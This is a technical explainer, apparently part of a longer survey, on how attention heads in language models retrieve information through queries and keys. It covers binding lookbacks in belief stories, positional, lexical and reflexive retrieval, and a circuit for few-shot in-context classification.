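The pointer and the address must have a large dot product after $W_Q$ and $W_K$ transform them, but they need not be identical. Earlier heads supply both, so a lookback needs both Q-composition and K-composition. An induction head, by contrast, can build its query from the current token alone.

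Prakash and colleagues suggest that training favours this arrangement because the model processes a story before the question. It can't work out every possible answer in advance, but it can store content with an address and retrieve it later.

### Two lookups in a belief story

Prakash and colleagues tested the idea on stories about what characters believe. In one, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The instructions tell the model that characters know only what they did or saw, and that it should otherwise answer "unknown". Answering the question "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" takes two lookbacks.

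The binding lookback finds the right drink. The token "beer" holds copies of the ordering IDs for "first character" and "first object", which serve as its address. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so the same two IDs reach the final colon and form the pointer. The payload is another ordering ID, "first drink", rather than the word "beer".

This ID then becomes the pointer of the answer lookback, where it matches the ID of "beer" in the story. Attention therefore goes to the "beer" token a second time, and the payload is now the word itself rather than its place among the drinks.

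A question about Bob and the cup combines the IDs "first character" and "second object". No drink has that address, and the correct answer is "unknown". When Prakash and colleagues changed only one of the IDs so that the pair matched a drink's address, the model named that drink instead.

### An answer that belongs to neither prompt

The clearest evidence comes from Prakash and colleagues, who patched the residual stream at the final colon in Llama 3 70B, using 80 pairs of stories that the model handled correctly. In the original story, the drinks are beer and then coffee, and the answer is "coffee". The other story introduces Carla and her cup first and uses new drinks, so the answer to the same question is "tea", the first drink mentioned.

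They copied the vector at the colon from the second story into the original, one layer at a time. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer". When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so the vector already held the retrieved word.

"Beer" is not the correct answer in either run. If the patch had no effect, the model would still output "coffee", and if the patch carried the answer itself, the model would output "tea". A reference to "the first drink" explains the result, because the first drink is beer in the original story and tea in the other. The result also rules out a pointer based on Carla's name, which would still lead to coffee in the original story.

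With only two drinks in the story, though, a patch might also produce "beer" just by suppressing "coffee". Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in Qwen2.5 14B when they repeated the test with three characters, three objects and three drinks, which leaves two possible wrong answers.

Similar patches at other tokens located the earlier steps in Llama 3 70B:

| Layers | Where | What the patches moved |
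|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | characters and objects in the story | their ordering IDs |
| 33–38 | drinks in the story | the address and the drink's ordering ID |
| 34–52 | final colon | ordering ID of the correct drink |
| after 56 | final colon | the drink itself |

One of these patches shows that the pointer and the address come from the same source. When Prakash and colleagues swapped the ordering IDs at the characters and objects, the answer stayed the same, because the pointer and the address changed together and still matched. When they also held the vectors at the drinks fixed, only the pointer changed, and the model named the other drink.

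The model uses a third lookback when the story includes a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". Patching that sentence alone changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens alone changed it after layer 31. Between these ranges, the answer changed only when both sets of tokens were patched. This is the AND-gate pattern again, since patching only the pointer or only the address leaves them mismatched. Prakash and colleagues suspect that this lookback retrieves the ordering ID of the character being observed, but they have not established this.

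These experiments replaced all or part of the residual-stream vectors, not the queries themselves. To find which heads read the pointer, Prakash and colleagues measured how strongly each head's query weights aligned with the directions that carry the pointer. The best-aligned heads were in the later layers, as expected, but this evidence is only correlational.

The mechanism also appeared in Llama 3.1 405B, and there was preliminary evidence for it in BigToM, an existing set of stories about beliefs. The layers were similar in BigToM, but the directions that carried the pointer differed from those in the restaurant stories, so the same mechanism can apparently use different directions for different kinds of text. Feng and Steinhardt's identifiers, by contrast, transferred between quite different tasks.

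Results from other models support the idea that binding depends on looking back. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) describes two entities with different colours to Qwen and Pythia models, then tries to decode the colours from the vector at one entity. Decoding recovered that entity's own colours only slightly better than the other's, and the advantage vanished after about 16 sentences of filler. The paper concludes that the models fetch the colour from its source when a question requires it, rather than keeping it in a lasting store.

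A model may make little use of information that is present at a token. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that a token can hold traits of both the current and previous entities, in largely separate directions, but that the models tested made only limited use of the previous entity's traits.

### Position, name or the answer itself

Ordering IDs worked well in stories with two or three characters. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that models also use two other kinds of pointer. They distinguish three ways to retrieve an entity:

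- Positional retrieval uses the group's place in the list.
- Lexical retrieval uses the word in the question, and finds the group that contains it.
- Reflexive retrieval uses a pointer that came from the answer's own token and leads back to it.

To separate the kinds of pointer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of prompts in which each kind leads to a different answer. In one pair, the original prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. The second is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Ann loves. At the last layer before the model retrieves the answer, they copied the last token's residual stream from the second prompt into the original.

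| What the copied vector refers to | Match in the original prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Second group (positional) | Joe loves jam | jam |
| Ann (lexical) | Ann loves ale | ale |
| Pie (reflexive) | Pete loves pie | pie |
| Nothing the model uses | Tim loves tea | tea |

In lists of 20 groups, Gemma 2 2B mostly followed the positional pointer when it indicated a group at the beginning or end of the list. When it indicated a group in the middle, the model followed it in only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers were near misses, such as the seventh group when the pointer indicated the sixth, and in others the model followed the lexical or reflexive pointer.

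The pattern held on two tasks in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran all ten of their tasks on only two of the models, so there is less evidence that the pattern holds across tasks than across models. As they lengthened the list from 3 to 20 groups, position became less reliable for groups in the middle. An overlap between the vectors for the middle groups may explain this, since a simple classifier could easily tell the first and last groups apart by position.

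These results limit Prakash and colleagues' account without contradicting their experiments. In a story with two characters, every group is at the beginning or the end, where position works best. A pointer and an address can still explain how the model retrieves an entity from a longer list, but an ordering ID is often too imprecise to be the only pointer.

### Why the answer needs a pointer to itself

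The causal mask explains why the model uses the reflexive pointer, which seems redundant because its source is the word to be retrieved. If the question is "What does Ann love?", the answer "pie" comes after "Ann" in the text, so attention can copy "Ann" to "pie" as an address, and a query containing "Ann" can find it. If the question is "Who loves pie?", the answer "Ann" comes before "pie", so attention cannot copy "pie" back to "Ann".

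Positional retrieval can still work, since the model can number Ann's place in the list without any information from later tokens. When the positional signal is too vague, the reflexive route offers another way:

1. A pointer to "Ann" forms at that token, and attention copies it forward to the first "pie".
2. When "pie" appears again in the question, attention finds the first "pie" and copies the pointer from it.
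3. The pointer reaches the last token and becomes part of a query that matches the key at "Ann".

The results fit this explanation. In groups of three entities, models relied mainly on the reflexive pointer when the answer came first and on the lexical pointer when it came last. When the answer was in the middle, they used both.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also blocked individual attention links in Gemma 2 2B. For questions whose answer came first in its group, accuracy fell to 6% when they stopped the queried word from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it in layers 8 to 12. For questions that could use the lexical route, accuracy stayed at 90% even when the queried word could not attend to any listed entity in any layer. The model can get the lexical pointer from the word in the question, but it has to get the reflexive pointer from the list.

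The copied vector might contain the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. In the example above, either would produce "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", which does not occur in the original prompt. A copied answer would still make the model output "cod", but a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to match. The model did not output "cod" when they patched the last layer before retrieval. It did when they patched one layer later, after retrieval had begun, so the model was able to output a word absent from its prompt.

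### Combining the three signals

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then built a simple formula to predict how the three pointers compete. If they indicate groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, the score for the entity in group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

The first term is a bell curve centered on the position, and its width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. The other two terms each raise the score of a single group. A softmax over the scores gives the predicted probabilities.

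They fitted the weights to Gemma 2 2B's answers on lists of 20 groups, then compared the formula's predictions with the model's probabilities on held-out combinations. The average similarity was 0.95, where 1 means identical distributions. The reported 95% agreement is this similarity score. It compares probabilities averaged over many prompts, so it doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers.

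| Version of the formula | Answer first in group | Answer in middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical signal | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive signal | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, spread over nearby groups | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, exactly one group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The paper's main comparison is between 0.95 for position combined with two other pointers and an average of 0.44 for position alone. The 0.44 comes from assuming that position always picks out exactly one group, and it is lower than the 0.50 from treating all 20 groups as equally likely. Allowing for near misses raises the average for position alone to about 0.76, so a large part of the improvement comes from describing position better and the rest from the other two pointers.

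The balance also shifts in longer texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the groups, up to about 10,000 tokens in total. The lexical signal weakened, and the positional signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this could help explain why models often miss information in the middle of a long context.

### The effect of position encoding

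All the models in these studies apply RoPE in every layer. Many newer models treat position differently from layer to layer, for example by applying RoPE only in layers where attention is limited to nearby tokens. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) ran Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test on 22 models, with 29 tasks and lists of 20 entities.

Positional retrieval was the most common of the three kinds in all 13 models with standard RoPE, but either lexical or reflexive retrieval was more common than positional in all nine models that vary position encoding by layer. The positional share of the three ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5 72B to 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model. These shares cover whole lists and exclude near misses, so they don't conflict with Gur-Arieh and colleagues' figure of 20%, which counts every answer and applies only to the middle of the list.

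The 22 models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models with 665 million parameters, trained with the same settings. Limiting attention in half the layers to nearby tokens did not by itself reduce positional retrieval. Removing RoPE from the other half as well cut the ratio of positional to other retrieval from 0.30 to 0.14. A classifier's accuracy at decoding an item's place in the list fell from 94.8% to 82.7%, while its accuracy for the object paired with each item stayed at about 99%. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that weaker ordering IDs make position less useful, but they have not tested whether this causes the shift.

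The small model used lexical retrieval in 57% of cases and positional retrieval in 18%, even with RoPE in every layer. These tests used a single task that favours lexical retrieval. This shows that the kind of pointer also depends on the task and perhaps on the model's size.

The shift helps on some tasks and hurts on others. When a prompt requested several stored values, the small model with RoPE in only half its layers answered 85.7% correctly, against 35.0% for the one with RoPE throughout. The model with RoPE throughout did better at picking one four-word key from four similar ones. When the keys shared two words, its accuracy was 84.6%, against 57.4% for the model with RoPE in half its layers. A query based on content may be less able to separate entities with similar content, and a record of their order would help there.

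### Patching queries and keys separately

Gandikota and colleagues patched the queries and keys directly in their study of Qwen3-VL-8B. As described earlier, binding heads at the shape word in the question locate the panel with that shape, relay heads carry its location to the final colon, and gaze heads read the panel's letter.

Each test used two runs with different images and questions. Suppose the original run asks about a star, and its image has a star in panel 1 and a heart in panel 5. The other run asks about a heart, and its image has a heart in panel 3 and a star in panel 4. Gandikota and colleagues copied queries, keys or both at the shape word from the other run into the original run, then recorded which letter of the original image the model gave.

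| Copied from the other run | Resulting match | Panel in this example | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries of 8 heads | heart in the original image | 5 | 81.0% |
| Image keys read by 8 heads | star in the other image | 4 | 83.1% |
| Both | heart in the other image | 3 | 95.0% |

The image keys therefore encode what is in each panel. Patching the image values that the binding heads read left the answer unchanged in 95.4% of cases. Gandikota and colleagues explain that these values encode only a panel's location, which is the same in both images.

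At the next stage, copying the queries of the 32 gaze heads from the other run made the model read the panel selected in that run 74.0% of the time, while copying the queries of random heads never did. This is more direct evidence for a pointer in the query than Prakash and colleagues had, because it changes the queries without changing the rest of the residual stream.

The binding heads' queries resemble lexical retrieval, since they search for the word in the question, and the gaze heads' queries resemble positional retrieval. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe different kinds of pointer competing in the same step, whereas here a search by content comes first and supplies the place for the next search. The two accounts describe different models and tasks, and image panels have fixed locations that items in a text don't have. Qwen3-VL also doesn't depend on the pointer alone. When Gandikota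 and colleagues blocked the gaze heads from attending to the image, the model still answered correctly in 88.2% of cases, because tokens between the shape word and the colon had also read the letter. Blocking both routes reduced accuracy to 2.6%.

When several panels contain the requested shape, the model has to list all their letters, so the pointer must change after each answer. To test how the model tracks its progress, Gandikota and colleagues took a run that had already given the letters from panels 2 and 4. They copied the vector at its last comma into the start of another run, where the matching panels were 1, 2, 3 and 6. If the vector stored a count of two finished answers, the model would continue with panel 3, the third match, and if it stored a list of finished panels, the model would start with panel 1. At layer 20, the copied vector made the model continue with panel 6 in 98.4%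 of cases, as expected if it marks everything up to panel 4 as done. The binding heads set this marker by matching each letter the model writes to the panel it came from.

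## Few-shot classification: matching a new example to labelled ones

Suppose a prompt contains a dozen lines such as "The soup was cold and the waiter rude -> bar" and "A gorgeous evening with old friends -> foo", then ends with "I would not go back to that place ->". A language model will usually continue with "bar". Nothing in its training connected "bar" with complaints, so it has to get the connection from the examples. Researchers call this few-shot in-context learning. A plain induction head would help little here, because it would match on the arrow, which comes before every label, and select all the labels equally. The model instead has to match the new sentence to examples of the same kind.

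Yu and Ananiadou (2024) gave an early account in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, which studied "foo" and "bar" labels in Llama-7B and GPT-J. Zeroing only the six heads that supported the correct label cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. In those heads, the values at the label positions held the labels. They proposed that the query and key matrices work as "two towers" that measure how similar the new sentence is to each example.

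In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) traced the intermediate steps in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The numbers below are for Qwen3-4B unless another model is named. Their main measure is the margin, which is how far the correct label's log-probability exceeds the other label's, measured in nats. A margin of one nat means that the correct label is about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

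### What a label token stores

Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt reverses the right answer and lowers the margin by 7.18 nats. Gao and Gao took the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 from the swapped prompt and patched them into the original, which produced 86% of that drop. (Patching the keys and values at every layer gives the full drop, but it would do so in any transformer, even an untrained one, because the two prompts differ only at those tokens.)

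They then left the labels alone and replaced one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class, so that a complaint now came before "foo". This lowered the margin by 2.87 nats. For the eight heads that attend most sharply to matching labels, the two experiments gave opposite results:

| Patched from the altered prompt | Labels swapped | One sentence changed |
|---|---|---|
| Values | −2.16 | +0.10 |
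| Keys | +0.56 | −0.55 |

The value therefore encodes the label's identity, and the key encodes the class of the sentence before it. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, so little else about the sentence affects the answer.

About twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 attend from a label token back to its sentence and write the sentence's class at the label token, which is K-composition. With two classes, they write along a single direction, which Gao and Gao call $u$. No single head accounts for more than 5% of the effect, and removing six of the identified heads did no more damage than removing six random heads from the same layers.

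Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, found a similar copying step for ordinary labels such as "positive". In Llama 3 8B, they blocked attention from each label to the colon just before it, where the model had gathered the sentence's meaning. Accuracy fell by only 3.4 points from 68.6%. Blocking attention from the final colon to the labels lowered it by 10.2 points. The model must have other ways to reach the answer, as expected when the labels have meanings of their own.

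Because the answer comes from values at the label tokens, the model should strongly favour words that have appeared as labels. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) found that models behave this way. When the examples used varied nonsense labels from a set of five, models gave those five labels a combined 42% to 67% of the probability.

### Two heads write the query

About ninety heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, attend from the final arrow to the labels whose sentences match the new one. Their queries need to contain the class of the new sentence, "I would not go back to that place". To find out where the queries get this class, Gao and Gao replaced the new sentence with one of the other class, which lowered the margin by 1.33 nats.

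Patching the outputs of just two heads at the arrow, L22h10 and L23h26, lowered it by 0.53, or 40% of the full effect. (L22h10 is head 10 in layer 22, counting both from zero.) Patching random pairs from the same layers changed it by less than 0.05. To see which components use what these two heads write, Gao and Gao repeated the patch while holding later parts of the network at their original values.

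| Held at original values | Drop in margin that remains |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 |
| Attention queries in layers 24–29 | 0.14 |
| Attention queries in layers 24–35 | 0.04 |
| The same queries and the MLPs in layers 30–35 | 0.01 |
| Only the MLPs in layers 30–35 | 0.66 |

Holding the later queries fixed removes 93% of the effect, so this is a clear case of Q-composition. The last row shows that the late MLPs normally offset part of the change. The other 60% of the effect of changing the sentence comes from elsewhere. A later search found two more heads, L20h5 and L23h25, that attend mostly to the new sentence and seem to have the same function.

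### Why the query and the key need not look alike

The output of L22h10 and L23h26 is almost perpendicular to $u$, with a cosine similarity of only 0.07. The model therefore does not use the simplest design, which would write $u$ at both the labels and the arrow so that they match.

They can still match because a head compares them only after multiplying one by $W_Q$ and the other by $W_K$. Take a residual stream with two entries and a head whose queries and keys have one. Let the class at a label be $u=(1,0)$ for complaints and $-u$ for compliments, and let the class at the arrow be $c=(0,1)$ or $-c$. If $W_K=(1\;\;0)$ and $W_Q=(0\;\;1)$, then

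$$u\cdot c = 0, \qquad \text{but} \qquad (W_Q c)(W_K u) = 1 \times 1 = 1$$

A complaint at the arrow scores 1 with a complaint's label and −1 with a compliment's label, although the codes at the arrow and at the label have nothing in common in the residual stream.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) showed in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that training finds such solutions. They trained a single attention head on a retrieval task in which the same variables reached the query side and the key side through different random matrices. The head chose the right source with 99% accuracy in most settings. In the directions it used for matching, queries and keys with the same value of a variable fell into the same cluster.

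The useful comparison is therefore between the two heads' output and the directions that the readers' queries respond to. If $\bar{k}_A$ and $\bar{k}_B$ are a reader's average keys for the two classes, adding a vector $c$ at the arrow changes the reader's preference between them by

$$(W_Q c)\cdot(\bar{k}_A-\bar{k}_B) = c\cdot W_Q^\top(\bar{k}_A-\bar{k}_B)$$

leaving aside normalisation and RoPE. Each reader thus has one direction, $W_Q^\top(\bar{k}_A-\bar{k}_B)$, that shifts its attention from one class to the other. Gao and Gao computed these directions for the readers in layers 24 to 29. The space they span contains 64% of the two heads' output, measured by squared length, compared with 4% for a random space of the same dimension. The output does not line up with any single reader's direction, so it seems to suit the readers as a group.

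### A formula for attention to matching labels

How much attention should a reader give to the matching labels? Suppose the prompt has $N$ labels, and $n_m$ of them follow a sentence of the same class as the new one. Adding a constant to every score leaves the softmax unchanged, so we can set the score of the non-matching labels to zero. Call the score of a matching label $L$ and the score of the sink, here the first position, $L_{\text{sink}}$. After exponentiation, the matching labels contribute $n_m e^L$ to the softmax total, the others contribute $N-n_m$, and the sink contributes $e^{L_{\text{sink}}}$. All remaining tokens together contribute some amount $n_{\text{rest}}$. If $Z$ is the total, the share of attention on matching labels is

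$$m = \frac{n_m e^L}{Z}, \qquad Z = e^{L_{\text{sink}}} + n_{\text{rest}} + (N-n_m) + n_m e^L$$

For the restaurant prompt, take twelve examples, six of them complaints, and a reader with the invented values $L=2$, $L_{\text{sink}}=3$ and $n_{\text{rest}}=4$:

$$m = \frac{6\times 7.39}{20.1 + 4 + 6 + 44.3} = \frac{44.3}{74.4} \approx 0.60$$

The six labels that follow complaints get 60% of the attention and the sink gets 27%. With four classes of three examples each, the formula gives 0.40.

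The formula is just the softmax with its terms grouped, so the claim to test is that each head keeps the same constants when the prompt changes. The data can't separate $n_{\text{rest}}$ from $e^{L_{\text{sink}}}$, because only their sum matters. Gao and Gao fitted the constants on twelve-example prompts with two to six classes. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. That tolerance is loose, though, since many of these heads put only a few hundredths of their attention on the matching labels.

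Predicting attention on new prompts is a harder test of the formula. With one example per class, the median error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama. With eighteen examples, it was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, about twice the limit of 0.07 that Gao and Gao had set, and the formula overestimated attention for more than 90% of heads.

In the invented case, going from six matching labels out of twelve to nine out of eighteen should raise their share of the attention from 0.60 to 0.67. But the real head L29h11 gave the matching labels 0.18 of its attention when there were six and 0.19 when there were nine. The sharpest readers gave the sink about 0.35 at both prompt lengths. The total attention on matching labels seems to stay nearly fixed as more are added, and Gao and Gao can't yet explain why. The constants are therefore reliable only near the prompt length used to fit them.

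### A signal that a label has repeated

Most text contains no labelled examples, so a model that always looked for a label to copy would often be wrong. Qwen gives the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six.

More examples also supply more evidence about the task, so Gao and Gao isolated repetition with pairs of four-example prompts. One prompt in each pair used "foo" and "bar" twice each. The other kept the same sentences but replaced the last two labels with new words such as "vex" and "baz". At the final arrow, the two kinds of prompt differ along one direction, $g$, with values of about +18 when labels repeat and about −21 when they don't.

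Sixteen duplicate-token heads in layers 1 to 9, like those in GPT-2's name task, detect repeated labels by attending from a label to its earlier copies. Heads in layers 20 to 23 then spread their attention evenly over the labels and carry the result to the arrow. In one test, removing the sixteen heads lowered the signal from +18.3 to −0.3. In a later test on fresh prompts, the signal fell only to +13, so it is uncertain how much of it comes from these heads.

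When Gao and Gao added $g$ to prompts without a repeated label, the sink's score fell by 1.75 to 3.65 nats relative to the matching labels' scores in three strong readers. In the invented case above, we can represent a prompt without repetition by raising $L_{\text{sink}}$ from 3 to 6. The matching labels then get only 10% of the attention, and the sink gets 88%. Lowering the sink's score by 3 brings the matching labels back to 60%.

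The signal works this way because of where it is. It reaches the readers at the arrow, so it can change their queries but not the keys at the labels. It is also the same whether the new sentence is a complaint or a compliment. Adding a fixed vector to the query can't favour whichever class happens to match, because a vector that raised the scores of complaints' labels would help with complaints and hurt with compliments. It can, however, raise or lower all the labels together relative to the sink. In the formula, the ratio of the sink's attention to that of the matching labels is

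$$\frac{e^{L_{\text{sink}}}}{n_m e^{L}} = \frac{e^{\,L_{\text{sink}}-L}}{n_m}$$

The prompt fixes $n_m$, so a signal in the query can change this ratio only through $L_{\text{sink}}-L$.

Adding $g$ also widened the gap between matching and non-matching labels by 0.34 to 0.48 nats. A fixed addition to the query should not do that on average, so $g$ presumably also affects other components before the readers. Only part of its effect on the answer passes through the readers' queries. When Gao and Gao removed the sixteen detectors and added $g$, the margin rose by 0.58 nats. Deleting $g$ from the queries of twenty readers reduced that gain to 0.43. With $g$ at double strength, the same deletion reduced the gain from 0.90 to 0.61. They have not found how the rest of the effect reaches the answer.

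The readers attend to the sink by default when there is nothing to retrieve. Ran-Milo notes that the proof that some tasks require a sink also applies, almost unchanged, to heads that must retrieve one marked token and ignore the others. The sink's value still affects the prediction. Qwen has no beginning-of-sequence token, so the sink is the first word of the prompt, and replacing its value with one from another prompt lowered the margin by 1.50 nats.

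Gao and Gao also trained small transformers from scratch to see when a repetition signal develops. When the examples always predicted the answer, the models solved the task without developing the signal. In another version, the answer was unpredictable when no label repeated in the prompt, so retrieval was useful only after a repetition. Four of five models learned this version, and all four developed a signal that partly controlled retrieval. Penalising useless retrieval is therefore enough to produce the signal in a small model. Training on ordinary text may have the same effect on large models, but this experiment can't show that.

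### Why the answer needs many heads

Removing any single reader lowers the margin by at most 0.09 nats. Removing twenty readers together lowers it by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers barely changes it.

Gao and Gao attribute this to limited output. Even one reader favours the matching class in its attention, if only weakly, but each head can add only a little to the logits. If a head gives a share $m$ of its attention to labels whose values differ by $\Delta v$, its direct contribution to the margin is at most

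$$\frac{m\,\lVert W_{OV}\,\Delta v\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}{\rho}$$

Here $w$ is the direction that raises the correct label's logit over the other's, and $\rho$ is the divisor in the final normalisation. No head in Qwen contributes more than 0.2 nats directly. The average margin on twelve-example prompts is 0.68, so producing it takes at least four heads, and a margin of 1.3 would take at least seven. Changing the new sentence's class can change a head's contribution by up to 0.4 nats, from +0.2 to −0.2, so a total change of 1.33 also takes at least four heads. In practice, 14 heads produce half of that change and 46 produce 80% of it.

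This argument explains the number of heads that write the answer better than it explains the number of readers. Of the 0.68 nats, attention in layers 21 to 29, where the readers are, directly contributes only 0.14. Attention in the last six layers contributes 0.66, and the late MLPs subtract 0.11. The bound covers only direct contributions, but much of what the readers write reaches the logits through these later heads and MLPs.

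Gao and Gao tested the idea by amplifying three readers. Doubling their output raised the margin by 0.25 to 0.40 nats, depending on the labels. With the other seventeen readers removed, multiplying the three's output by four recovered only about half of the lost margin with rare-word labels and almost none of it with "foo" and "bar". If output size were the only limit, the three should have been able to replace the others, so the others evidently carry information that the three lack.

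### Heads that oppose the latest label

Another 24 heads, in layers 22 to 34, lower the logit of the label that appeared last. They resemble the negative name movers in GPT-2. Removing them raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, compared with 0.22 nats for random heads.

These heads seem to correct a bias in the readers, which score the last label 0.5 to 0.85 nats higher than the first. Without the opposing heads, the model favours whichever label came last. Yu and Ananiadou traced part of the same bias to position encoding, and reduced it by 17% by removing position's effect on the attention of their selected heads. In Qwen the correction works only on average. Reordering the examples leaves the mean margin unchanged, but changes the margin by more than one nat in half of the prompts.

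Gao and Gao also tested how well their selected heads work alone, by replacing every other head's output at the arrow with that head's output from a different prompt. Keeping 79 heads reduced the margin for labels like "foo" and "bar" from 0.55 to 0.27, while keeping 189 raised it to 1.44. They consider the larger circuit complete and attribute the excess to the opposing heads it leaves out. But its margin is further from the full model's than the smaller circuit's is. The test also leaves the computation at the label tokens untouched, so it covers only how the model reads the labels, not how it stores the classes.

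### How the three models differ

The division between value and key appears in all three models, but the heads that do each job vary.

| | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers with readers | 21–29 of 36 | 21–29 of 36 | 14–27 of 28 |
| Heads that write the query | two supply 40% | spread over more heads | spread over many heads |
| Effect of changing an example's class that passes through twenty readers | 57–60% | all of it | 45–54% |
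| Part of the readers' effect that depends on later heads and MLPs | about 64% | about 64% | none found |
| Prompts without a repeated label that still get a label | 10% | not reported | 67% |

Llama's repetition signal is much less effective at preventing retrieval. Removing the sixteen duplicate-token heads shifts the signal in the expected direction in all three models, but the margin on prompts with repeated labels changes as predicted only in Qwen. In Llama, some heads that behave like induction heads on a standard test keep the readers' attention on the sink, and removing them raises the margin by about one nat.

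Llama's opposing heads are hard to find one at a time. No head in layers 16 to 27 changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats when removed alone. Removing the 24 that ranked highest as opposing heads together raised the margin by 1.90 nats.

### Failed predictions and other labels

The prediction for the eighteen-example test was one of several that failed. Gao and Gao expected that removing the seven heads with the largest direct effects would cut the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats, but it fell by 0.16, with a 95% interval that included zero. They also expected fine-tuning on prompts with many examples to strengthen the heads that oppose the latest label, because a bias towards recent labels reduces accuracy on such prompts. After 400 training steps, those heads were no stronger, but the model depended about three times as much on its readers.

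Another prediction failed when the labels had meanings of their own, such as "animal" and "food". Gao and Gao predicted that at most ten more heads would matter in the last eight layers, but found 37. The heads that read the context therefore depend partly on the label to be copied. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a head's behaviour on varied text rarely matched what a narrow task suggested.

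When the labels are meaningful words, the model also uses knowledge from outside the circuit. Qwen's margin was 5.40 nats with the natural labels and 0.35 with "animal" and "food" exchanged in every example. Half the sum of these margins, 2.87, measures how strongly the model follows the examples, and half the difference, 2.52, measures how strongly it follows the words' meanings. Across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the influence of the examples grew faster than that of the meanings, and the margin with exchanged labels rose from −0.03 to 1.05.

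The circuit can store only what the model already represents about a sentence. For instance, Qwen never learned to label words by whether they had an even number of letters, and Gao and Gao found at the arrow no direction that encoded this. When they wrote a class direction by hand at both the matching labels and the arrow, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. Writing it at only one of the two had almost no effect. This shows that the later steps can use such information, but not that the model could have found it, because they used the correct class to choose the labels.

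Their detailed account covers two classes, short sentences, single-token labels and at most twelve examples, but not prompts whose examples contradict one another. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) studied such prompts in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, using tasks such as inferring an arithmetic operation. One wrong example among up to eight lowered accuracy by 16 points on average, and the size of the drop depended on the wrong example's position. When the wrong example made Qwen3-4B switch to a wrong answer on the arithmetic task, the new answer followed that example's rule 81% of the time. Simply adding up the matching labels would favour the majority, so the model must give some examples much more weight than others.

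## Persuasive text in multiple-choice questions: how keys redirect attention

A language model that correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital may switch to "Sydney" after a passage that argues for Sydney. In a study first posted in May 2026, researchers traced such switches in four open models: Llama-3 8B, Gemma-3 12B, OLMo-2 7B and Qwen3 4B. They put the passage before the options in multiple-choice questions, so each option could attend to it. The passage could then change the keys that a later head compares with its query. In GPT-2's name task, the causal mask prevents such a change to the keys, so the query has to change instead.

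### Finding the option and naming its letter

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model must find the right option and then output its letter, and some models can do only the first. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla, a family of Google DeepMind models, on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68% when it answered by letter. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 26% by letter, which is about chance, but 32% when the researchers scored the text of the options instead.

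In the large model, "correct letter" heads attend from the final token to the letter of the right answer and raise its logit. The letter B comes before the text of option B, so its key can't encode whether that text is correct. Lieberum and colleagues split each query and key into its average and a remainder, which gives the attention score four terms, as in the AND-gate example. Only the product of the two remainders distinguished the correct letter from the others. The keys seem to identify the letters, partly by their place in the list, and the query selects one of them. This explanation accounted for only a third to a half of the effect when random letters replaced A to D.

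The query gets its information from earlier heads, mainly head 18 in layer 24. These heads attend from the final token to the end of the correct option's text. Lieberum and colleagues called them content gatherers but did not determine how they find the correct text.

Later work suggests looking at the line break after each option. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) trained simple classifiers on the vectors at these line breaks in two models that could predict whether the preceding option was correct. The position of the winning option was decodable once the model had processed the last option, but its letter became decodable only in later layers, near the point where the model answers.

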